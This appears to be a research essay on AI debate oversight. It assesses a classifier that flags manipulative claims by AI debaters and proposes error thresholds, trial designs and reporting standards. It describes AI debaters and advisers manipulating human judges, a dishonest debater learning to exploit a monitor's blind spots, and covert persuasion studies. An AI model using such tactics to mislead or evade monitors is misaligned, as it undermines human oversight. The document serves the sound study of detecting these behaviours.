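Reviewers could detect the problem by labelling a fresh random sample of the new debater's subclaims, including unflagged ones. In a sample of 250, they would find about 50 manipulative subclaims, of which Bob would catch about 20. The 95% interval for his sensitivity would be 28% to 54%, well below the old figure of 80%. The developer could then discard the old calibration and estimate the prevalence from the new labels.

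## What do false alarms and missed manipulation cost?

To choose Bob's threshold, a developer has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. That depends partly on whether the judge sees a flagged subclaim with a warning or never sees it.

### When is a flag worth raising?

Let p be the probability that a subclaim is manipulative, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake only if the subclaim is fair, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_FP. Not flagging is a mistake only if the subclaim is manipulative, so its expected cost is p·C_FN. Bob should flag when the first cost is lower than the second, which happens when

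p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so Bob should flag many subclaims that are probably fair. *Can We Trust the Judge?* suggests a threshold of 0.7, which is right only if a false alarm is about 2.3 times as bad as a miss (0.7/0.3). The essay gives no reason for this ratio.

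The rule also requires p to be a calibrated probability, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the subclaims that score 0.7 are manipulative. Bob's score is a weighted sum of bias indicators, so there is no reason to expect it to be calibrated. If reviewers found that only 20% of subclaims scoring 0.7 were manipulative, a threshold of 0.7 would make sense only if a miss were four times as harmful as a false alarm.

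Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose half the subclaims in a test set are manipulative, and a score of 0.7 there correctly indicates a 70% chance of manipulation. If only 5% of subclaims in real debates are manipulative, the same score corresponds to a chance of about 11%.

The rule can also show whether a detector is worth using. The table applies two cost ratios to the three detectors compared earlier on 1,000 subclaims, 50 of them manipulative. The less serious error counts as 1 unit of cost.

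| Detector | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a false alarm costs 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 10 | 95 | 195 | 229 |
| Cautious | 34 | 8 | 348 | 52 |
| Silent | 50 | 0 | 500 | 50 |

Bob is the best choice if missing manipulation does a lot of harm. At the ratio of harms implied by a threshold of 0.7, the silent detector, which never flags anything, is slightly better than the cautious one, because only 67% of the cautious detector's flags are right.

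Correct flags may also do harm. Withholding Eve's 99.9% figure would remove a misleading frame but also an accurate number. A warning might not stop the manipulation from working. C_FN should therefore be the harm a flag would prevent. If a warning prevents only half the harm, a miss that seemed ten times as harmful as a false alarm counts as only five times as harmful, and the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.17.

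### Withholding or warning?

Withholding an argument is especially risky in debate because the question may depend on a single point. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, that point is whether a passport will arrive in time. If the judge never saw Bob's reply about expedited passports, the judge would probably choose Alaska because of an objection Bob had already answered.

Suppose withholding Alice's inspection report lowers the chance of the right verdict by 30 percentage points, withholding one of her minor points lowers it by 1, and missing a manipulative subclaim lowers it by 3. The cost rule gives a threshold of 30/33, or 0.91, for the report and 1/4, or 0.25, for the minor point, so no single threshold suits both. Bob could use a higher threshold for important subclaims, but the debaters may disagree about which those are.

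Withholding also hides Bob's mistakes from the judge. If he removes Alice's rebuttal, for example, Eve's claim will look unanswered. With a warning, the judge can still read the evidence and decide Bob was wrong. But the judge might discount good evidence, distrust everything else the debater says, or ignore the warning. Under either policy, the judge might assume Bob has approved whatever he didn't flag.

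Zaman also proposes using Bob's flags in further training. Honest debaters will then learn to leave out their sources if Bob regularly flags expert quotations, and dishonest debaters will learn to use misleading statistics if he regularly misses them.

### What if Bob flags one side more often?

False alarms do the most damage when they fall mainly on the honest debater. Suppose Alice has 12 fair points and Eve has 8, all equally strong, and the chance that the judge picks Alice equals her share of the points the judge sees. The table shows what happens when Bob withholds some of the points.

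| Alice's points withheld | Eve's points withheld | Overall false positive rate | Chance of the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 60% |
| 3 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 25% | 60% |
| 3 of 12 | None | 15% | 53% |
| 6 of 12 | None | 30% | 43% |

In the second row, Bob withholds a quarter of each side's points, and this doesn't affect the verdict. In the third row, his overall false positive rate is lower, but the right verdict is less likely because all his mistakes count against Alice. In the fourth row, Eve becomes the more likely winner.

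Warnings can have a similar effect if the judge counts them. Suppose Alice makes 20 fair subclaims and Bob flags 16% of them, or 3.2 on average. Eve makes 17 fair subclaims, of which Bob flags 3%, and 3 manipulative ones, of which he flags 80%. She gets about 2.9 flags on average. A judge who counts flags would therefore tend to see Alice as slightly more manipulative than Eve.

A debater with good evidence may have more reason to cite inspectors and warn of real dangers, and current models tend to mistake both for bias triggers. A detector that flags truthful arguments more often than misleading ones would remove some of the advantage that truthful arguments need for debate to work. The imbalance could also favour the honest side.

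### Do warnings improve judgement or only increase distrust?

A warning should make people doubt manipulative statements more than fair ones. If it makes them doubt everything, they will believe fewer false claims but also fewer true ones. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true subclaims and 40% of false ones before a warning, and 70% and 28% after it. The judge is no better at telling true subclaims from false ones, because d′, which measures that ability, is about 1.1 in both cases.

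Research on misinformation provides some evidence about this problem. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw social media posts containing fact-checks, advice on spotting bad information, or news coverage of misinformation. They then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

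In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also reduced belief in the true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. The American effects had disappeared a week later. Results in Poland were similarly mixed, and none of the effects in Hong Kong were significant.

Only the fact-checks in the United States increased the gap between ratings of true and false statements. Even this result is uncertain, because Higham argues that differences in average ratings can suggest people have become better at telling true statements from false ones when they have only changed how much evidence they require.

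ROC curves can show whether people have become better at telling true items from fake ones or just more likely to call any item false. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) uses them to reanalyse five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two games that teach players common misinformation techniques. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any item false but did not improve discrimination. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a general warning about misleading information reduced belief in both true and false headlines.

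Later studies disagree about such training. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. But *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that *Bad News* improved discrimination between true and fake Indian headlines. The larger analysis gives some reason to think training can help judges, though the benefit may depend on the game and the news items.

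Extra distrust could be harmful because people may already be too sceptical. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants, found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

A label might also have no effect. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Labelling policy messages as written by an AI or by a human expert did not change how persuasive they were, although most participants believed the labels. But a label about authorship gives no reason to think that an argument is faulty, so a flag that explains the fault might have more effect.

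Unlike most of these interventions, Bob's warnings apply to particular statements. If he flags manipulative statements much more often than fair ones, even a simple warning could help the judge distinguish them. The general studies suggest that frequent flags might also make judges suspicious of the unflagged statements.

Pointing judges to the evidence might work better than telling them to be suspicious. In the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues found that judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that "Check when the faults occurred" would be a more useful flag for Eve's statistic.

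### Can judges correct a mistaken flag?

Zaman's warning version assumes that judges can recheck a flagged subclaim and decide whether the flag is right. Automation bias could interfere with this, because people tend to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to contrary information. So could confirmation bias, the wider tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

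Recchia and colleagues tested how well people could check a model's answers. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Each had two possible answers. For each question, participants went through four steps:

1. They gave a probability for each answer.
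2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always. About half also saw GPT-4's suggestions for checking that answer.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave final probabilities.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 73% with its suggestions and 74% without them, which was not a significant difference. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have done at least as well as either group. In the first of two waves of participants, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse (72%, against 74%). The difference in the second wave was not significant.

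Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research helped somewhat. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

The suggestions may not have been good enough. Experts reviewed those for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The subjects were also difficult, and 20 minutes may have been too short to find a mistake.

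An earlier experiment by the same team had a similar result. In it, 192 people answered four questions each and could talk to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people using it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The team also re-examined an influential study in which people working with a model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can improve accuracy without anyone finding the model's mistakes, and it offers little protection once the model outperforms its judges on every topic.

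These results suggest that asking a judge to reconsider a flagged statement may not correct a false alarm. A judge who expects Bob to be right could look for signs of manipulation in Alice's warning, notice that it is frightening, and become more confident in the flag. Telling judges how often flags are right might help. If Bob's precision is 30%, as in the earlier example, judges should know that most of his flags are mistaken.

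However, the participants evaluated answers to factual questions, not flags, and nobody argued against GPT-4 in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple procedures they tested. In a full debate, Alice could challenge a flag and point to the inspection report. Opposition may help people overcome a mistaken starting belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points among sceptical judges who had initially misjudged the claims.

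### Is manipulation that is hard to detect also weaker?

If the manipulation Bob misses has little effect, a high false negative rate might be tolerable. The main evidence for this comes from a long field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot for everyday use, and participants used it normally for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

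- The first group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The second group's chatbot had no such instruction.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, this corresponded to a shift in support of about 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift could be zero.

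The small effect was partly due to limited exposure. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. But even among people who saw the arguments because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words in sentences naming basic income per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

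The first group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the second group did and was less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to make covert persuasion stronger without making it easier to detect.

This conclusion may not apply to debate. In the experiment, the chatbot hid its aim by rarely mentioning the subject. In a debate, every speech is about the subject, and the judge knows that both sides want to persuade. Only the technique is hidden, as with Eve's statistic. The 1-point and 21-point effects compare brief, occasional arguments with a sustained conversation, not subtle manipulation with obvious manipulation.

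In a smaller but perhaps more relevant experiment, the same team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a positive view or a balanced one. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. One-sided information can therefore have a larger effect when people are already discussing the subject.

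Other evidence suggests that manipulation can be effective without being obvious. In Liu and colleagues' debates, biased rhetoric shifted verdicts even though only 30% of judges correctly named the side using it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could both raise and lower belief in the theories. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against them.

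Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections could reverse the increase in belief. A missed subclaim may therefore do less harm if the opponent can answer it. If Alice points out that every fault in the bridge occurred last winter, Eve's statistic may become much less persuasive even though Bob never flagged it. A miss is more serious when Alice doesn't notice the problem or has no room to reply.

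Recognising persuasion doesn't necessarily stop it from working, either. The open conversation about basic income moved participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, even though they rated the chatbot as much more biased and more intent on persuading them than participants who discussed a neutral topic did. The chatbot may have persuaded them with good arguments, so this need not be a failure of judgement. But it is another reason to doubt that a warning alone would neutralise a manipulative statement.

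One trial can't show that covert influence is always weak. It covered one policy, and the researchers deliberately restrained the chatbot and gave it instructions instead of training it to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study. Other features of the trial probably made persuasion easier, such as a topic on which few people have firm views.

Small effects could also matter more in training than in a single conversation. If a trick raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, no judge is likely to notice. Over 10,000 debates, though, the standard error of the win rate is half a percentage point, so the gain is twice the standard error. Training could therefore gradually reward the trick, and later versions of the debater might use it more effectively.

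### How low does the miss rate need to be?

Irving's debate protocol, which he published for UK AISI, allows human answers to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, which is one way to set a limit on errors.

To connect this to Bob, treat each subclaim as a question for the judge. Let π be the share of subclaims that are manipulative, m Bob's false negative rate and f his false positive rate. Suppose a missed subclaim leads to a wrong answer with probability k, and a false alarm does so with probability g. If the judge makes no other errors, the protocol requires

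kmπ + gf(1 − π) ≤ ε

This example is an illustration, not part of Irving's proof. Suppose the error limit ε is 1%, 5% of subclaims are manipulative, and half of the manipulative subclaims Bob misses lead to a wrong answer. If he raised no false alarms, he could miss up to 40% of the manipulation. If he flags 10% of fair subclaims and a tenth of those false alarms lead to a wrong answer, false alarms cause errors on 0.95% of all subclaims, and he can miss no more than 2% of the manipulation. If he flagged only 1% of fair subclaims, he could miss about 36%. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more manipulation could therefore exceed the error limit because of the extra false alarms.

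Error rates also depend on which questions are asked. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters choose to ask them. Human errors might be rare on normal questions but common on the debaters' questions, because debaters can steer towards those people get wrong. Similarly, Bob might miss only 2% of ordinary manipulation, with all the misses involving misleading statistics. If Eve learned to use only misleading statistics, he would miss nearly all of her manipulation. With the same prevalence and the same chance of a wrong answer, misses alone would then cause errors on 2.5% of subclaims, above the 1% limit.

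It is also unclear how to choose ε. In the discussion of Irving's post, one reader asks how to measure human error on questions with no known answers. One suggestion is to compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. Another is to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. The second method finds how much error debate can tolerate while remaining useful, which may be less than safety requires.

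A large ε also makes it harder for an honest debater to win, because the opponent is allowed to overrule that fraction of human answers. The same reader points out that the answers relevant to any one dispute may be a tiny fraction of the total. If so, the opponent could overrule all of them, and even a small allowance for Bob's errors might prevent an honest debater from proving a true statement.

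## What experiment would test the classifier inside a debate?

Even if we measured Bob's error rates accurately, they would not show whether Bob helps a judge. The judge might ignore correct flags, or the passages Bob flags might have little influence on the judge. A full test therefore needs three stages.

| Stage | Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labelled debates | Compare Bob's flags with people's labels on new topics and new debaters | How often Bob is wrong under a stated definition | Whether flagged passages sway anyone |
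| 2. Readers | Show readers either a passage or a neutral paraphrase, chosen at random | Whether flagged wording changes opinions more than unflagged wording | Whether flags help a judge |
| 3. The whole procedure | Randomly assign judges to debates with or without flags | Whether flags lead to more correct verdicts | Whether Bob can cope with debaters trained to evade him |

### Stage one: error rates on unseen debates

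Annotators read whole debates and label every subclaim before they see any of the classifier's flags. The developer keeps some topics and some debating models out of the training data, then tests the classifier on every combination of familiar and new topics and debaters. Suppose that with familiar debaters it misses 20% of the manipulation on familiar topics and 22% on new ones, but with new debaters it misses 45% on both. Training it on more topics would then do little good, but training it on more debaters might help.

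The developer needs roughly 250 manipulative subclaims to measure a false negative rate of about 20% to within five percentage points. If each debate contains 20 subclaims and 5% of subclaims are manipulative, annotators have to label about 250 debates, or more if Bob's errors cluster within debates.

Bob could easily fail at this stage. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) wanted a classifier to detect manipulative tactics in an AI adviser's replies. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (κ between 0.35 and 0.49). A language model hardly agreed with them (κ between 0.01 and 0.11), so the team gave up on the classifier. If Bob did this badly, there would be little point in showing his flags to judges. But the third stage could still test whether accurate flags would help, and so whether a better detector is worth building.

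### Stage two: do flagged passages sway readers?

A writer paraphrases each flagged passage in neutral language. Readers see the debate up to and including that passage, in either its original or paraphrased form, then rate how likely each side is to be right. The difference between the two sets of ratings is the effect of the wording. The developer also has to test unflagged passages in the same way, because any lively sentence may have some effect. Bob is finding influential wording only if flagged passages have a larger average effect than unflagged ones.

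The paraphrase must keep the content the same. For *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025), GPT-4o added emotion to arguments or removed it, and crowd workers rated how similar each pair was in content. The average rating was 4.5 out of 5, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) set stricter limits on edits that added emotion to fallacious arguments. The instructions allowed only wording changes for loaded words and vivid language, but allowed one new sentence for storytelling and imagery. A new sentence can add content, so wording changes give a cleaner comparison. The detective-story debates had a similar problem because Liu and colleagues gave the long-winded side an extra supporting reason, which may have persuaded some judges by itself.

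A paraphrase can't test for a missing fact, so Eve's statistic needs three versions:

- **Original:** "The bridge has been free of faults on 99.9% of days in forty years."
- **Neutral:** "The bridge has had about fifteen days of faults in forty years."
- **Complete:** "The bridge has had about fifteen days of faults in forty years, all of them last winter."

The difference between the first two versions shows the effect of the percentage, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of leaving out the timing.

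The effect of one passage is probably small, so the developer would have to average over many. Suppose 200 flagged and 200 unflagged passages each go to 20 readers in the original wording and 20 in the paraphrase, for a total of 16,000 readings. If readers' changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, as they did among Smith and colleagues' participants who saw no warnings, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.2 points between the average effects of flagged and unflagged passages. It would need more readings if the effect varied a lot from passage to passage.

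The analysis should also separate passages that move readers towards the right answer from those that move them away from it, because fair warnings can sway people too.

### What are the closest experiments so far?

No published experiment appears to have shown a manipulation detector's flags to people judging a debate. Several have tested parts of the procedure.

| Experiment | Two sides argue? | Known right answer? | Deliberate manipulation? | Warnings |
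|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Smith and colleagues | No | No | Yes | On particular replies |

In Smith and colleagues' main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering them towards risky investments. About half used an interface that tagged manipulative replies and explained the tactic and the hidden motive. People without this interface moved 15.3 points towards the AI's objective on a 100-point scale, and people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

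That is a large effect, but Bob might not achieve it, because the tags came from the AI's own plan for each reply rather than from a detector. All the participants also interacted with a manipulative AI, so the experiment could not show how much false alarms would harm an honest AI.

The interface also told people that the chatbot could be manipulative, and that general notice may have caused much of the effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings given before the conversation reduced persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%) without flagging any particular statement. Telling people which way the AI would argue made no significant difference.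 If a trial compared Bob's flags only with no flags, the effect it measured might therefore be one that any warning would have had.

### Stage three: which groups should the trial compare?

Judges in the trial decide questions with known answers. The developer assigns each judge at random to see no flags, Bob's flags, random flags, or flags that match the reference labels.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
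|---|---|
| Bob's flags and no flags | The total effect of adding Bob |
| Random flags and no flags | The effect of seeing any flags, through general suspicion or slower reading, for example |
| Bob's flags and random flags | The value of Bob's choice of what to flag |
| Reference flags and no flags | How much flags that always match the labels would help |
| Reference flags and Bob's flags | The cost of Bob's errors |

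For the random flags, the developer counts Bob's flags in each debate and puts the same number on randomly chosen subclaims. In the earlier example, Bob flagged 13.5% of subclaims and 30% of his flags were right. Random flags would be right about 5% of the time, because 5% of the subclaims were manipulative. Spreading them across both speakers also removes any tendency to flag one side more. For a further group, the developer could keep Bob's count for each speaker and place the flags at random among that speaker's subclaims. If these flags worked as well as Bob's, judges would probably be counting flags instead of using them to examine particular statements.

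Giving some participants random help is an established control. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared several kinds of AI explanation with no AI and with a random version of the explanation. Such controls matter because people may perform differently just because they believe an AI is helping. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants did better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even when they had been told to expect it to perform poorly.

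Warnings and withholding need separate groups because withholding also removes evidence. The trial has seven groups, two for each of the three kinds of flag and one without flags. Withholding subclaims at random shows how much worse judges do when they simply see fewer arguments.

The developer also has to decide what to tell judges about the flags. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports that people detected lies better with an AI's guesses when they knew how accurate it was, but not significantly better when they didn't. But telling judges that random flags are nearly always wrong would reveal which flags are random. In the main trial, the developer could tell everyone who sees flags that some may be mistaken. A smaller trial could test whether stating Bob's precision makes his flags more useful.

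### Which debates should the judges see?

The trial could start from a good study by Rahman and colleagues, who used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They chose claims that had plausible false versions, didn't give away the answer in their wording, and weren't likely to change in truth soon. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and judges could question them after each round. Judges recorded an answer and their confidence before and after the debate. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, so 70% is a reasonable baseline for the trial.

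The team recruited 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Accuracy rose by about seven points in both groups (from 64.2% to 71.1% and from 62.0% to 69.0%). The 4.7-point improvement for sceptics in the paper's abstract is debate's advantage over a single adviser, and it was not statistically significant.

The trial should differ from this design in two ways. First, judges should read finished debates. If they questioned the debaters, each judge would read a different debate, and the groups would no longer differ only in their flags. Alice can't challenge a mistaken flag in a finished debate, so a later trial should allow her to.

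Second, some debates need deliberate manipulation. Rahman and colleagues found that their debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely used stories or appeals to empathy. Similar debates would give Bob plenty of chances to raise false alarms but few to catch manipulation. Liu and colleagues' method of rewriting one side's speeches could add the manipulation. Because the other side's speeches stay the same, the original and rewritten debates can be compared directly, but the opponent never exposes the manipulation.

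| Who manipulates | Effect of accurate flags on correct verdicts | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | None, because there is nothing to flag | False alarms that make the honest side lose |
| The dishonest side | More correct verdicts | Misses, or flags that judges ignore |
| The honest side | Possibly fewer correct verdicts | Judges who treat a flag as evidence against the answer |
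| Both sides | Depends on whose manipulation works better | One side receiving more of the correct flags |

When the honest side manipulates, an accurate detector can make the judge's verdicts less accurate, because its flags weaken tricks that were pushing the judge towards the truth. The developer should report results separately according to which side manipulates, because the overall result depends on how many debates of each kind the trial includes.

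The experiment also needs to balance speaking order within each question. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time, then made a second version of every debate with the order swapped.

### What should the trial measure?

The main outcome is the share of correct verdicts. The experiment should separately measure harm to the honest debater as the drop in the honest side's win rate in debates where neither side manipulates. If the honest side wins 70% of these debates without flags and 66% with Bob's flags, his false alarms make it lose four more debates in every hundred.

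Judges should also rate individual subclaims as true or false, so that d′ can measure how well they tell the two apart. Scoring these ratings requires separate truth labels, because a subclaim that deserves a flag can still be true. Judges can't rate subclaims they never see, so comparisons with the withholding groups should use only subclaims that both groups saw. Rating every subclaim may make judges read more carefully, so some should give only a verdict.

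The trial should also record time, since flags might improve verdicts only by slowing judges down. Rahman and colleagues' judges took about 11 minutes per debate. If Bob's flags and random flags add equal time but only Bob's improve verdicts, the extra time probably doesn't explain the improvement.

#### Confidence and meta-d′

A judge's confidence is useful if it is higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. If flags made judges equally confident in every verdict, a developer could no longer use confidence to pick out the more reliable ones.

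The Brier score is one simple measure. It is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Rahman and colleagues' judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single adviser, so their confidence after debate was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%.

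The three-agent proposal suggests meta-d′, which measures how well confidence separates a person's correct judgements from their mistakes. It is the d′ that an ideal judge, who used all the available information when reporting confidence, would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A judge with a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 1.2 has an M-ratio of 0.8. Guggenmos (2021) found in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that this ratio was about average among participants in a large collection of psychology experiments, although the proposal treats it as typical of experts.

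Guggenmos recommends at least 400 judgements per person, and far more if people are right only about 60% of the time. At 20 subclaims per debate, 400 judgements take 20 debates, or nearly four hours at 11 minutes each. Rahman and colleagues' judges completed an average of 8.8 debates, which would give only 176 judgements per person. In studies with fewer than 200 judgements per person, Guggenmos found that 4% of M-ratios were unrealistically low (below 0) and 10% were unrealistically high (above 1.5).

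Even 400 judgements may not be enough to compare individuals. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures and found that most gave inconsistent results for the same people across sessions. Rahnev also warns that mixing conditions can distort the scores, and a debate mixes easy and difficult subclaims. The M-ratio can also change when d′ does, so flags that improve judges' accuracy might appear to change how well judges know their own mistakes. The Brier score is therefore a safer main measure of confidence, and meta-d′ can be added for judges who complete enough debates.

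### How many judges does the trial need?

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% correct, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent verdicts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The first bracket combines the significance level with the chance of detection. The second bracket adds the variances of a single verdict in the two groups. The denominator is the square of the difference to be detected.

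Verdicts from the same judge are not independent, because some people are better judges than others. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the two best judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them, while average accuracy was 84%. If each judge gives ten verdicts with a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, times as many verdicts, which is about 2,400 per group, from 240 judges.

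The seven groups together would need 16,800 verdicts from 1,680 judges. At 11 minutes per verdict, this is about 3,100 hours, or roughly $55,000 at the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues offered. A developer could save money by testing warnings first and adding the withholding groups only if the flags seem to help. Letting each judge try several kinds of flag would also save money, but bad flags in one debate might make the judge ignore good ones in the next.

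Previous debate experiments were much smaller. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 verdicts after debate. With that many verdicts in each of two groups, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more. Carro and colleagues had 507 judges across five procedures. They calculated that they needed at least 200 people, but they assumed a "medium" effect. In a comparison of two groups, that would be a rise from 70% to roughly 90%.

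Even five points may be optimistic. The biased rhetoric that Liu and colleagues tested shifted verdicts by 8.6 points. If Bob caught 80% of such rhetoric and a warning removed half its effect, he would recover only about 3.4 points, and only in debates where the dishonest side manipulates. Detecting an effect that small would take about 2,700 independent verdicts per group, all from such debates.

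Many wrong verdicts also have causes other than manipulation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges got 161 of 953 verdicts wrong. Most of the mistakes in debates happened because the correct side argued poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations. Flagging the other side's rhetoric can't give judges the missing evidence.

Showing that Bob does little harm is harder than showing that he helps. To rule out a fall of more than two percentage points in the honest side's win rate, the developer would need about 8,200 independent verdicts per group from debates without manipulation. A smaller trial that finds no significant harm could easily have missed a fall of that size.

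The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, so a pilot should measure it before the developer chooses a sample size. UK AISI asks for small trials in its research agenda to improve the design of later experiments. The trial also needs many different questions, as do the tests of Bob's error rates.

### What should the developer report?

Studies of AI systems that diagnose disease have a similar problem. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* argues that without agreed reporting rules, readers struggle to judge these studies or compare their results. The table below shows a suggested minimum report for a manipulation detector, with invented figures that continue the earlier example of 1,000 subclaims, 50 of them manipulative.

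| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Label definition | The subclaim meets the written conditions for a bias trigger; two annotators read the whole debate without seeing Bob's flags |
| Unit | One subclaim |
| Prevalence | 5% (50 of 1,000) |
| False negative rate | 20% (95% interval 11% to 33%) |
| False positive rate | 10% (95% interval 8% to 12%) |
| Threshold and how the developer set it | 0.7, chosen on separate debates before the test |
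| Audit of unflagged text | Annotators read all 865 unflagged subclaims and found 10 manipulative ones |
| Results by group | False positive rate of 16% for the side defending the true answer and 3% for the other side; separate rates for each topic, debater and type of bias |
| Effect on verdicts | 72% correct with Bob's warnings and 70% with random ones (difference of 2 points, 95% interval −1.5 to 5.5); separate results for withholding and for each kind of debate |
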